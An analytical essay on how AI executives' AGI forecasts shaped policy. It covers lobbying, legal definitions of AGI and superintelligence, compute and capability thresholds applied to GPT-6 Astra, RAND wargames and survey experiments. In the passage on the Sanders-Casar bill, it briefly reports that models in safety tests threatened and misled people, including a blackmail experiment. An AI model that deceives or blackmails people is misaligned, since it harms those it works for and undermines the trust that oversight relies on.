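| Support | Incentives for companies that follow the rules | Finance, power, data, fair use, government customers | Public money for measurement research | Power, faster permits, government customers |
| Restrictions on rivals | None specific | No advanced chips for China, a ban on Huawei chips in allied countries | Control of chips, chipmaking equipment and models | Wider chip controls and stricter enforcement |
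| Rules for the industry | Licences or registration, tests, published results | Voluntary cooperation, relief from state rules | Compulsory tests before release, security standards | Government testing first, compulsory tests if evidence supports them, transparency |

OpenAI changed its position more than Anthropic did. Its request for relief from state laws was consistent with Altman's 2023 testimony, because a company can want one federal licence instead of fifty state regimes. But the federal arrangement Lehane proposed was to be "purely voluntary", so it would have removed the state rules without adding compulsory federal ones. Anthropic kept asking for chip controls and testing, but moved from compulsory tests for every new model to compulsory tests if the evidence justified them. It also added a large request for electrical power.

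The groups partly overlap. Testing rules burden every developer but may burden a small one more than OpenAI or Anthropic. Chip controls hold back Chinese developers but also cost Nvidia, an American company, some sales. Government purchases support the companies that win the contracts, although Clark argued that the purchases would also teach officials how AI works.

Anthropic is the clearest case of a company attaching different requests to the same date. In the spring of 2025 it told the White House and California that powerful AI might arrive around the end of 2026. It asked the White House for power stations, chip export controls and government testing, and it asked California for transparency rules. The requests are broadly compatible, because Anthropic asked each government for things within its power, and a state can't control chip exports. Altman, by contrast, gave senators no AGI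 date in 2023, when he asked for licences. When he later asked for infrastructure instead, he gave a date, and there was a new president.

A predicted date for AGI does not determine which policy is right. A government that believed AGI would arrive by 2029 might subsidise American companies so that they built it first, inspect them more strictly, or try to slow everyone down. Executives recommended each of these policies between 2023 and 2026.

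### Claims and responses

Companies usually combined claims about advanced AI with policy requests, partly because the White House had asked for recommendations and congressional committees routinely ask witnesses what the government should do. A company would have included requests in its submission whether it sincerely believed AGI was two years away or was exaggerating.

Officials also gave companies some things that the officials themselves had probably wanted already. The AI plan included faster permits for data centres and power, which Anthropic and OpenAI had both requested. But Anthropic, in its submission, thanked the administration for making energy a priority from its first day in office, weeks before either company sent its submission. This overlap is therefore weak evidence that AGI claims changed anyone's mind.

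The companies also adapted to their audience. Anthropic told the Trump administration that powerful AI would come "during this Administration", and Altman told a Republican-led committee that AGI would come during "President Trump's time in office". OpenAI's submission opened with a quotation from Trump about American dominance. In 2026 Johnson said that hasty regulation would lose the race to China, much as OpenAI had argued against state laws. He may have learned the argument from the companies, or OpenAI may have chosen it because Republicans already believed it.

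Hanna and Bender argue that promises of AGI helped motivate both Stargate and the House's 2025 vote for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Son's speech makes the link to Stargate plausible. But they name no legislator who voted for the ban because of AGI, and many Republicans had other reasons to dislike state regulation.

In September 2026, three rival chief executives agreed in public that AI was moving too fast, and President Trump dismissed the idea within days. His response makes it harder to believe that officials simply do what AI executives tell them. Trump had welcomed Altman's forecast in January 2025, when it came with an investment he could announce. Altman told him about AGI and the $100 billion in the same 25-minute call, and accounts of the call don't show which impressed him, or whether he would have backed the data centres without the mention of AGI.

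## What governments wrote into laws, bills and strategies

A US law of December 2025 requires the Pentagon to plan for AGI but does not define the term. Other official texts define AGI or superintelligence, some so strictly that no existing system qualifies and others so loosely that several might. A loose definition does little harm in a plan, but in a criminal law it could determine who goes to prison.

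### From a Manhattan Project to a committee

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published 32 recommendations. Its top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the commission described AGI as systems that are at least as good as people "across all cognitive domains" and would also outdo the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only matched an ordinary person at everything would not meet the second part of this description, so the commission was asking Congress to fund something close to superintelligence and calling it AGI.

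Martina and Tong (2024), in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, reported for Reuters that the commission stressed partnerships with private companies but gave no specific investment strategies. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, who also advised the head of the software company Palantir, told them that countries that exploit rapid technological change first can often shift the balance of power. That is a reason to want to win a race to AGI, but it isn't evidence that China was in one. Chan later testified that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use rather than build AGI, which suggests that China was not racing to build it.

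In February 2025 Axios (2025) found a broad desire in both parties to outcompete China. But Congress created only a committee by law that December, thirteen months after the commission's report.

Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, introduced a bill in July 2025 to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Defense Department. The text, in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 2604* (2025), defines AGI as systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". Because the definition requires only "potential", a lawyer could argue that it covers a model that fails at most cognitive tasks today but could do them after more training.

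Congress included a similar committee in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, the annual law that sets defence policy, but left out the definition of AGI and dropped the term from the committee's name. Section 1535, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), mentions AGI in four of the committee's six duties, yet it defines "innovation ecosystem" and not AGI. Lawfare, a site on national security law, noted the omission and said the term commonly means AI that could automate most jobs that now require human thinking. News coverage still described it as a committee on AGI, as in DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025).

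The committee must prepare policy for AI "more advanced than any existing" system, including systems that "approach or achieve" AGI. It must also forecast which technologies might lead to AGI, find out whether adversaries are pursuing it, and work out how human commanders can override AI. The Pentagon's second-highest civilian and the country's second-highest military officer co-chair the committee, whose members include at least thirteen senior officials.

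None of them has to decide whether a particular system is AGI. The duty to plan for more advanced systems would cover any successor to today's best model, so Congress could delete the term AGI from that duty and change almost nothing. The law's dates matter more than the term. If the committee meets only as often as the law requires, once every three months from April 2026, it will have met about three times before its report is due on 31 January 2027. The law expires at the end of 2027, so the committee would already have closed if AGI arrived in 2028, which would still be within Altman's forecast to the Senate.

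*FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026), With Honor's list of suggested measures for the next defence act, would give the Pentagon's chief AI officer a longer-lasting duty to address threats from AGI.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gives no date for AGI. It argues that America must build faster to win the AI race, and it asks a government centre to test whether leading models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The administration gave Anthropic and OpenAI much of what they had requested without writing their forecasts into its strategy.

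### How "next year" reached Brussels

In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told a conference on the EU's budget that officials had thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she added.

In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, von der Leyen (2025) argued for a more flexible budget. She said the EU had allocated 90 percent of its current budget in advance, and the flexible arrangements were worth less than 4 percent. Her examples of an unpredictable future included AI, floods and heatwaves. Her conclusion did not depend on whether human-level reasoning comes in 2026 or in 2050, because the EU has a reason to keep some money free if nobody knows what AI will do over a seven-year budget.

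The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, filed a freedom of information request asking where the claim came from. The Commission eventually supplied its sources, which were statements by Amodei of Anthropic, Altman of OpenAI and Huang of Nvidia, according to Combs (2025), in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*.

Scientists then asked von der Leyen to withdraw the sentence. In an open letter, they called the executives' words "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" (copied in a Czech blog post, peberanek, 2025, *AI a velká očekávání (4)*). The letter had 73 signatories on its first day, 10 November (MLex, 2025, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*), and more than 200 a week later.

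The disclosure shows whose statements the Commission relied on but can't show why the three men made them, so the letter's claim about motive needs other evidence. The Commission may also have stated the forecast more firmly than its sources did. In March, Anthropic had told the White House that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". If the Commission relied on a similar statement, it turned a possibility into an expectation and kept only the first year of the range.

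The Commission replied that it was not predicting human-level AI next year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. "Responsible planning is not guessing the future, it's preparing for different scenarios," a spokesperson said in RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. That is a sensible way to plan, but it doesn't fit the speech, which had mentioned a single scenario and a year.

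By autumn 2026, von der Leyen's date looked more plausible than the signatories had expected. GPT-6 Astra could work out the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people needed, so it would be hard to argue that AI was nowhere near human reasoning. But the Commission had taken its forecast from three people who sell the technology, apparently without an independent check.

The ICCL also complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, after finding that a Commission response to a document request contained at least one link generated by ChatGPT. The Commission answered that humans always oversee its use of AI, according to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*.

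The forecast's effects are harder to identify. Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, find the same thinking in the AI Continent plan, where the Commission expects the next models to bring "a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence". The Commission published that plan in April 2025, a month before the speech, so the speech cannot have been its source. Shrishak and Birhane link such language to costly decisions, including the EU's aim to triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years. Data centres already used 22 percent of Ireland's electricity in 2024. Their other example, a chatbot for Commission staff that costs about €7 million over three years, is weaker because an office might buy one without any view about AGI.

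### Britain and China

In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, published before ChatGPT existed, the British government promised to take seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AGI whose goals differ from those of people. Company lobbying since 2023 cannot explain that promise, although DeepMind had been working on AGI in London for a decade by 2021.

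Britain used the term "frontier AI" rather than "artificial general intelligence" when it hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The governments that signed the summit's declaration, including those of the United States and China, agreed to work on frontier AI, which they defined mainly as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Because this definition compares models with other models, nobody has to settle what human intelligence is, and the standard rises as models improve.

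Chinese official usage is hard to translate. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng* and for precautions against its risks. The phrase can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", which would cover an ordinary chatbot. Beijing's city government used it that May for measures that included computing power, training data and large language models. An American official who reads "AGI" in the translation may conclude that China has joined a race to build superhuman machines, when the original could be about catching up with ChatGPT.

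China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is easier to interpret because it sets targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI. These targets support Chan's account of Chinese priorities at the time, though a public plan can't rule out a secret programme.

### Bills against superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres in March 2026. The draft text (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) quotes the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others, calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), also cites industry leaders. Musk had said he would slow AI down if he could, and Hassabis and Amodei had both spoken in favour of slowing down or pausing if others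 did the same. The Commission had used statements by unnamed AI executives to argue for flexible spending, whereas Sanders quoted executives by name to argue for halting construction of the data centres their companies needed.

In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further and proposed a ban on superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it as AI that can "match or exceed" humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Because a system only has to match humans, the bill would ban AGI as well. It would also ban any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, however narrow its other skills.

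When the sponsors unveiled the bill on 23 September, both Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and the Associated Press described a system that "exceeds" human cognition, leaving out "match". Either the sponsors had narrowed the definition or the reporters had shortened it. "Match or exceed" would ban an AI system exactly as good as a competent professional in forty fields, while "exceed" would allow it until it improved.

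*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the penalties would include up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders compared the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but superintelligence would be harder to identify in court than a nuclear weapon. To convict an engineer of building it, a prosecutor would have to prove how many domains make a "broad range" and which humans set the standard. American courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague for ordinary people to know what they forbid, and this one would be vulnerable to such a challenge unless the new regulator supplied a test.

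Casar also described a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists these as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify the system's own functions. Naming specific abilities is an improvement, but "deceive humans" is very broad. Models on sale in 2025 had already threatened and misled people in safety tests, such as the blackmail experiment that Clark described to Congress. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, so officials would have to decide how much deception would bring a system under the ban.

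Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn’t be playing such games". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a more measured approach.

That week, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake, and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He meant something different by the word than Sanders and Casar, who want prison sentences for people who build superintelligence. As he uses the word, superintelligence already exists and America leads in it.

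The meaning of AGI also shifted during an interview that Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, gave to the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) traces three descriptions in their conversation. The first is doing anything a person can do at a computer, "but better", the second is "extraordinarily capable A.I. systems", and the last is systems that can replace people in "cognitively demanding jobs". Salvaggio objects that calculators would meet the last description. People speak loosely in interviews, so this is not very damaging to Buchanan, but a minister who drafted a law from the transcript could choose almost any threshold for AGI.

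### GPT-6 Astra under three kinds of threshold

A legislator who wants a duty to apply from a certain level of AI upward can define that level by comparison with humans, by the computing power used in training, or by specific dangerous abilities. These three definitions give different results for GPT-6 Astra.

| Threshold | Example | Does Astra meet it? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level ability | Sanders and Casar's summary: "match or exceed" humans across a broad range | Disputed | A ban, if the bill became law |
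| Computing power | EU AI Act: more than 10²⁵ operations in training | Almost certainly | Safety duties, and possible evaluation by the Commission |
| Dangerous ability | US order of June 2026: "advanced cyber capabilities" | Very probably | A voluntary government review of up to 30 days |

Whether Astra counts as AGI under the human-level test depends on the wording, and three American texts written within two years would probably classify it in two or three different ways. Astra very probably has the "potential" that Rounds's bill required, as did weaker models before it. It may match people across the "broad range" in Sanders and Casar's summary, since Brockman thinks it is AGI and many of its scores are excellent. The US-China commission's definition required a system to beat the sharpest human minds at every task, and nobody has shown that Astra does.

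The computing test is much easier to apply. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. The developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

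OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios. If each chip did 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, a plausible rate for recent hardware, together they would do 10²⁰ per second and pass the European threshold in about 28 hours. California's 2025 law on advanced AI sets a threshold ten times higher, which Astra would have passed in less than twelve days. Training the largest models takes much longer than that, so the exact rate hardly matters.

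The threshold uses computing power as a proxy for danger, but the relationship between the two can change. If algorithms doubled in efficiency each year, as Amodei estimated in 2023, then after three years a developer could build the equivalent of a 10²⁵-operation model with an eighth of the computing power, well below the threshold. The threshold also does not account for improvements made after training. Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games depended heavily on the software around it, although the computing power used to train it stayed the same. The drafters anticipated part of this problem, so the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold and can change the number.

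Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, uses the third kind of threshold and does not mention AGI. It requires agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are powerful enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. According to Tom's Hardware, an earlier draft set the limit at 90 days.

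Astra fits this threshold better than the other two, because hacking was the risk for which OpenAI itself had rated the model "critical". The NSA's test is secret, so outsiders can't check whether its threshold matches OpenAI's. Brockman said the government had found nothing to change in its review. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, stresses that the review is voluntary. The order expressly creates no requirement for a licence or advance approval, so under its terms OpenAI could have released Astra even if the reviewers had objected.

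Within about two weeks of the order, however, US authorities used other powers to force Anthropic to block access to its latest models over national security concerns, Hürriyet Daily News reported. Anthropic and its partners said that one of the models, Mythos, could search vast amounts of code for unknown security flaws and chain them together. Officials did not have to declare Mythos AGI to block it. European users lost access too, and a Commission spokesman said such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Euronews (2026). Companies would probably consider this when deciding whether to volunteer for the next review.

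In the EU, a developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the computing threshold, or of learning that it will. But the Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market, as Constantin points out. It can then demand information, run its own tests and, if it finds a serious risk, order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, but a dangerous model might do its damage in its first week on the market.

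The European Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began only in August 2026. In May it was still relying on companies' goodwill. Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not yet agreed to give the Commission access to Mythos. By 31 July the Commission had a new team of 38 people to deal with AI risks (McNeil, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, 2026). Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and several members of the European Parliament signed a letter urging the Commission to use its powers in full, according to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia.

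Defining covered models by named abilities also leaves gaps. The American order covers only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but could guide an amateur through building a biological weapon would not be a covered frontier model. California's law uses computing power to determine which developers it covers, and a list of catastrophic harms, including help with weapons capable of mass casualties, to determine what the largest of them must assess. This seems the most workable of the designs so far, because a company can count its operations before training ends, and officials can add a newly discovered danger to the list without redefining intelligence.

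### The case for a broad term

Governments often have to prepare for things they can't define well. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that backed the Pentagon's committee, argues that preparing for future AI risks "requires planning and leadership today." Congress didn't insist on an exact definition of AGI, so the committee's members can study anything that looks like a large step beyond current systems. With an exact definition, they might have spent their first meetings arguing about whether a system fell within their remit, or ignored a dangerous one that failed the definition on a technicality.

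Governments also lose little if they are wrong about AGI. If it doesn't arrive for thirty years, the Pentagon will have spent some of its senior officials' time on a report about advanced AI that it would probably have wanted anyway. Britain would lose even less from its 2021 sentence about AGI.

The defence is much weaker for the Manhattan Project proposal, because the commission wanted Congress to commit public money to acquiring a technology before anyone could tell whether the project had succeeded. It fails for a ban with prison sentences. The more money or liberty a measure would take from people, the more exactly it has to define its trigger. The companies' own safety frameworks already work this way, using capability thresholds.

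A broad term can also delay action, because an official told to prepare for AGI may wait for somebody to announce it. But Mythos alarmed the US government in June 2026, three months before Brockman welcomed people to the AGI era.

### Washington and the next Congress

Some of Trump's advisers had dismissed the idea of imminent AGI. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, wrote on X that "doomer" predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had been wrong. He pointed out that several companies had models of similar quality and none was pulling ahead. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea a harmful distraction. Both favoured light regulation, so their scepticism suited their policy. Companies that want power stations have a similar interest in predicting an early date.

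A year later the president spoke of a race to win superintelligence and still rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. His administration had moved from doubting AGI to boasting of superintelligence, but its view of regulation had not changed much. The main exception was the new voluntary review of hacking abilities.

Cappelletti considered Sanders and Casar's bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. A new Congress takes over in January 2027, but any bill it passes will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

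Democrats also disagree about what to regulate. Sanders and Casar want to ban superintelligence, while Representative Ro Khanna wants an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", which does not require defining superintelligence. The Pentagon's report on AGI is due on 31 January, in the new Congress's first month.

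## Exercises and experiments on how AGI claims change decisions

Outsiders can rarely watch officials respond to a company's AGI claim, but RAND has simulated this in an exercise. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the exercise, in which participants play the president's senior security advisers. They learn that an American company says it has reached AGI and wants the government's help.

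### The Two Moonshots exercise

Each run has two turns. In the first, the players receive US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to pursue a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support because its system has crossed a performance threshold that the company claims represents AGI. The players discuss what this means for national security, consider options from their fictional staffs and recommend a course of action to the president.

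RAND uses much the same format for its series of "Day After AGI" exercises, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail. Ten to 16 invited people meet for two hours and need no preparation. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, an expert briefs the group on the crisis, and notetakers record the discussion. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. At the end, the players reconsider the advice they gave in the first turn.

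By October 2025, RAND had run 52 of these exercises with nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, according to RAND's Rich Girven. At two hours each, that is about 13 players per exercise. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. Several of the other scenarios don't depend on anyone claiming to have AGI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes how 119 people responded to a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games about economic disruption. In Two Moonshots, the company makes a claim about AGI and a request at the same time, which is closer to what executives do.

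The players had to decide whether to believe the company, and whether China could plausibly reach AGI in a year. They wanted the government to be able to find out for itself what AI developers were doing, at home and abroad. Their task was easier than that of the officials Altman reportedly briefed in 2017, because their own intelligence agencies had told them about the Chinese programme. They only had to judge whether the money and the deadline were realistic.

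Participants also debated what was holding AI companies back. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they looked for ways to give the laboratories proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. OpenAI's requests to the White House in March 2025 also included money and energy. The players always heard about the Chinese programme before they heard from the company, so the exercise can't show whether they would have been as generous to a company that claimed AGI when China had no such programme.

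### Definitions, deadlines and first-mover advantage

The players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had. Predd and colleagues found that this estimate depended in turn on how each player defined AGI. Everyone had heard the same 12-month deadline, but that was for building the system, and the players still had to judge how soon afterwards the system could hurt the United States.

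Suppose two officials have read the same intelligence report and both expect AGI to exist in 12 months. The ordinary way of making policy, with reviews by every agency and a vote in Congress, would take 18 months. One official thinks of AGI as a machine that can improve itself and break into almost any network. She expects the danger to begin as soon as the machine exists, so the ordinary process would finish six months too late. Her colleague thinks of AGI as extremely good office software and expects China to need three more years to turn it into military power. He expects the danger to begin in month 48, which would leave the government 30 months to spare. The two would give the president very different advice.

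Players who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to develop it favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Their reasoning is easy to follow if the advantage lasts forever, because arriving even a month early would then bring enormous gains and might seem worth almost any sacrifice. If a rival could catch up in six months, the same sacrifice would bring only a six-month lead.

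The players' views on first-mover advantage also affected how seriously they considered options that would help American AI but could make relations with China less stable in a crisis. Knowing when AGI would arrive would not have settled their disagreement about how a Chinese lead would threaten the United States. Nor would it have shown them whether an advantage would last, which they wanted the government to be able to assess quickly.

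They also disagreed about whether falling behind China or threats to humanity posed the greater danger. Those more worried about falling behind tended to recommend countering China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. A company that announces AGI to get support may therefore persuade some listeners that the government should slow it down.

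In a survey about economics, Karger and Kuusela (2026) similarly found that experts disagreed about AI's economic effects mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable systems would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about the pace of progress. The experts strongly favoured targeted measures such as retraining, while the public also supported a job guarantee and a universal basic income. The survey collected opinions about economic policy rather than advice in a security crisis, but it is another reason to doubt that people who agreed on a date would agree on what to do.

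### What RAND's games can and can't show

Two Moonshots had no control group. To measure the effect of the company's AGI claim, RAND would have to compare groups that heard the claim with groups that heard the same request without the claim. For example, the company might tell half the groups that it had reached AGI and the other half only that its model could find unknown software flaws unaided. If both halves gave similar advice, the term "AGI" would probably matter little.

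RAND never meant the exercise as a test of this kind. Girven describes the goal of the series as preparedness rather than prediction, and the games seem well suited to that. If a group discovers during a game that it cannot check a company's claim, it has learned something useful, even if real officials would behave differently.

RAND also chose its players. For the Robot Insurgency scenario, it looked for people whose offices dealt with AI policy, added agencies whose work AGI might affect, and then took recommendations from invitees and its own experts. Of the 50 players in those four runs, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts at RAND or elsewhere. In one run, 11 of the 12 players were analysts. The mix in Two Moonshots may have differed, but people who agree to spend two hours on an exercise about an AGI crisis probably take the idea more seriously than the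 average official.

The players also had no lawyers to consult and no voters to answer to, and nobody would suffer if their advice was bad. This could make them bolder than real officials, but it could also make them more thoughtful, since a cabinet secretary in a real crisis would be defending a department and perhaps a career.

RAND's method of analysing the games creates another difficulty. Its analysts searched the notes for judgements that the players' decisions depended on, so they were likely to find some in any scenario. In Robot Insurgency, the advice depended on who had launched a cyberattack. In Viral Uplift, it depended partly on whether AI was a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats. Finding such judgements in Two Moonshots is therefore unsurprising. The more interesting result is that one of them concerned the definition of AGI, which officials could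 discuss long before any crisis.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* over four years. It concludes that AI races are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial to avoiding catastrophe. These conclusions may well be right, but a pattern that recurs across the games could come from their rules as easily as from the way governments behave, and running more games would not solve this problem.

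Smith and colleagues suggest that future runs of Robot Insurgency might let players trace the cyberattack quickly, to see whether that helps. RAND could do the same with Two Moonshots by giving only some groups a reliable test of the company's system. Comparing the groups would show whether better information reduces disagreement among players, or whether they still disagree about China and safety once they accept the same facts.

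### The roundtable in the US Capitol

In September 2025, a month before RAND published *Two Moonshots*, about 80 people from government, industry, universities and civil society met in the US Capitol to discuss AGI. The Federation of American Scientists organised the meeting with the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that also paid for it. Two Democratic members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, took part. The federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises the discussion without attributing comments to individuals.

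Panellists broadly agreed that confusion over what AGI means makes it harder for policymakers to assess risks and design responses. They wanted to define AGI by what a system can do in the world, and saw little use in a score on a single test, such as the law school admission exam. Speakers offered three such descriptions. Officials applying them to the company in Two Moonshots would look for different evidence and have a different amount of time, depending on which description they used.

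| Description of AGI | What officials would need to check | When the effects might begin |
|---|---|---|
| General mental labour, like "millions of programmers" limited only by computing power | Whether the system can finish ordinary jobs, and how many copies the company can run | As employers adopt it, perhaps over several years |
| A "deception machine" that leaves governments and armies unsure what is true | Whether it can mislead trained analysts on a large scale | As soon as somebody uses it this way |
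| A system that can "automate the process of automation" | Whether it greatly speeds up the company's own AI research | At once, inside the laboratory |

A system could fit one description and not the others. For example, an AI that produced flawless propaganda might be useless at research. Defining AGI by capability therefore helps only if officials agree on which capability they mean.

The Federation suggests that agencies use thresholds such as the ability to automate large parts of research and development, to work autonomously over long periods, or to contribute meaningfully to military or strategic decisions. These are better than "AGI", but still loose. The last, for example, is broad enough to include a good map. An agency would also have to say how many days count as a long period and how much of the research a system must do.

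The roundtable is weaker evidence than one might expect from the number of participants, because Oliver Stephenson, who works on AI policy at the Federation, had written a paper for them to read beforehand that said there was "little agreement on what AGI means". The confusion is real, so some participants might have reached the same view without the paper. But the summary doesn't identify a decision that went wrong because of the confusion.

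Participants were also sceptical of a Manhattan Project for AI, which the US-China commission had proposed. The original project was secret and under central government control, whereas private companies now lead AI development in many countries. The participants thought AGI played a fairly small part in Chinese strategy. If they were right, the $200 billion programme in RAND's scenario is useful as a stress test but unlikely to happen.

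Dates mattered much less at the roundtable than in Two Moonshots. Participants noted that past forecasts of AGI had been unreliable, though experts' predicted dates had been getting earlier. They concluded that the government should focus on "no-regrets" steps such as testing AI models, planning for emergencies and sharing information with developers.

The two groups were probably thinking about different kinds of decision. A government testing office is fairly cheap and would be useful whether AGI came in 2027 or 2047, so nobody needs a date to justify it. Bypassing normal procedures or risking a confrontation with China makes sense only if time is very short. An executive's predicted date therefore matters most for the most drastic measures, where a wrong date would also do the most damage.

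### A survey experiment on dates

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested how predicted dates affect the public. They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to threaten jobs by a particular year (2026, 2030 or 2060), and the control group read no date. The article appeared in *The Journal of Politics*, and UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) gives the main results.

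Earlier dates generally did not make people more worried about losing jobs. They also did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three groups that had read a date were more concerned about technological unemployment than Menon and Zhang's control group, but their views on policy were no different.

UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that the texts mentioned software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses among the workers AI might replace. Only the 2060 date significantly increased worry about job loss, the opposite of what one would expect if nearer threats were more frightening. The researchers suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable. The result could also be due to chance. If none of the dates had an effect, three independent comparisons at the usual 5 percent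 standard would produce at least one false positive about 14 percent of the time.

A null result from a sample this size rules out large effects but not small ones. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 610 people. For a policy that half the public supports, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 5.6 percentage points. An early date could therefore have raised support by three or four points without the experiment reliably detecting it, but is very unlikely to have raised it by 15.

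The experiment's forecast came from unnamed experts, so the result doesn't show whether people would trust a chief executive more or less. The forecast was about jobs, and a warning about war or biological weapons might have had a different effect. Participants answered in early 2024, when a forecast for 2026 may have sounded absurd. After GPT-6 Astra, people might take a date two years away more seriously. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that announcing an early date is enough to make voters demand action.

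### Definitions in opinion polls

There is less evidence about definitions. In an October 2025 poll, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked Americans separately about "Expert-level" and "Superhuman" AI. Respondents expected superhuman AI to take much longer, and few thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to it. So people seem to distinguish the two when a pollster defines them, but politicians often don't define them. Nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, but that question was about advanced AI in general.

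AIPI, another advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters for its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) to test whether their preferences changed with the wording of the questions. Most preferred measures for the safe deployment of AI to either an outright ban or no regulation. This finding concerns the choice between policies, not the meaning of AGI.

A pollster could test the two wordings of Sanders and Casar's proposed ban on superintelligence by asking half the respondents about banning AI that can "match or exceed" humans and the other half about banning AI that "exceeds" them. Any large difference in support would come from the definition.

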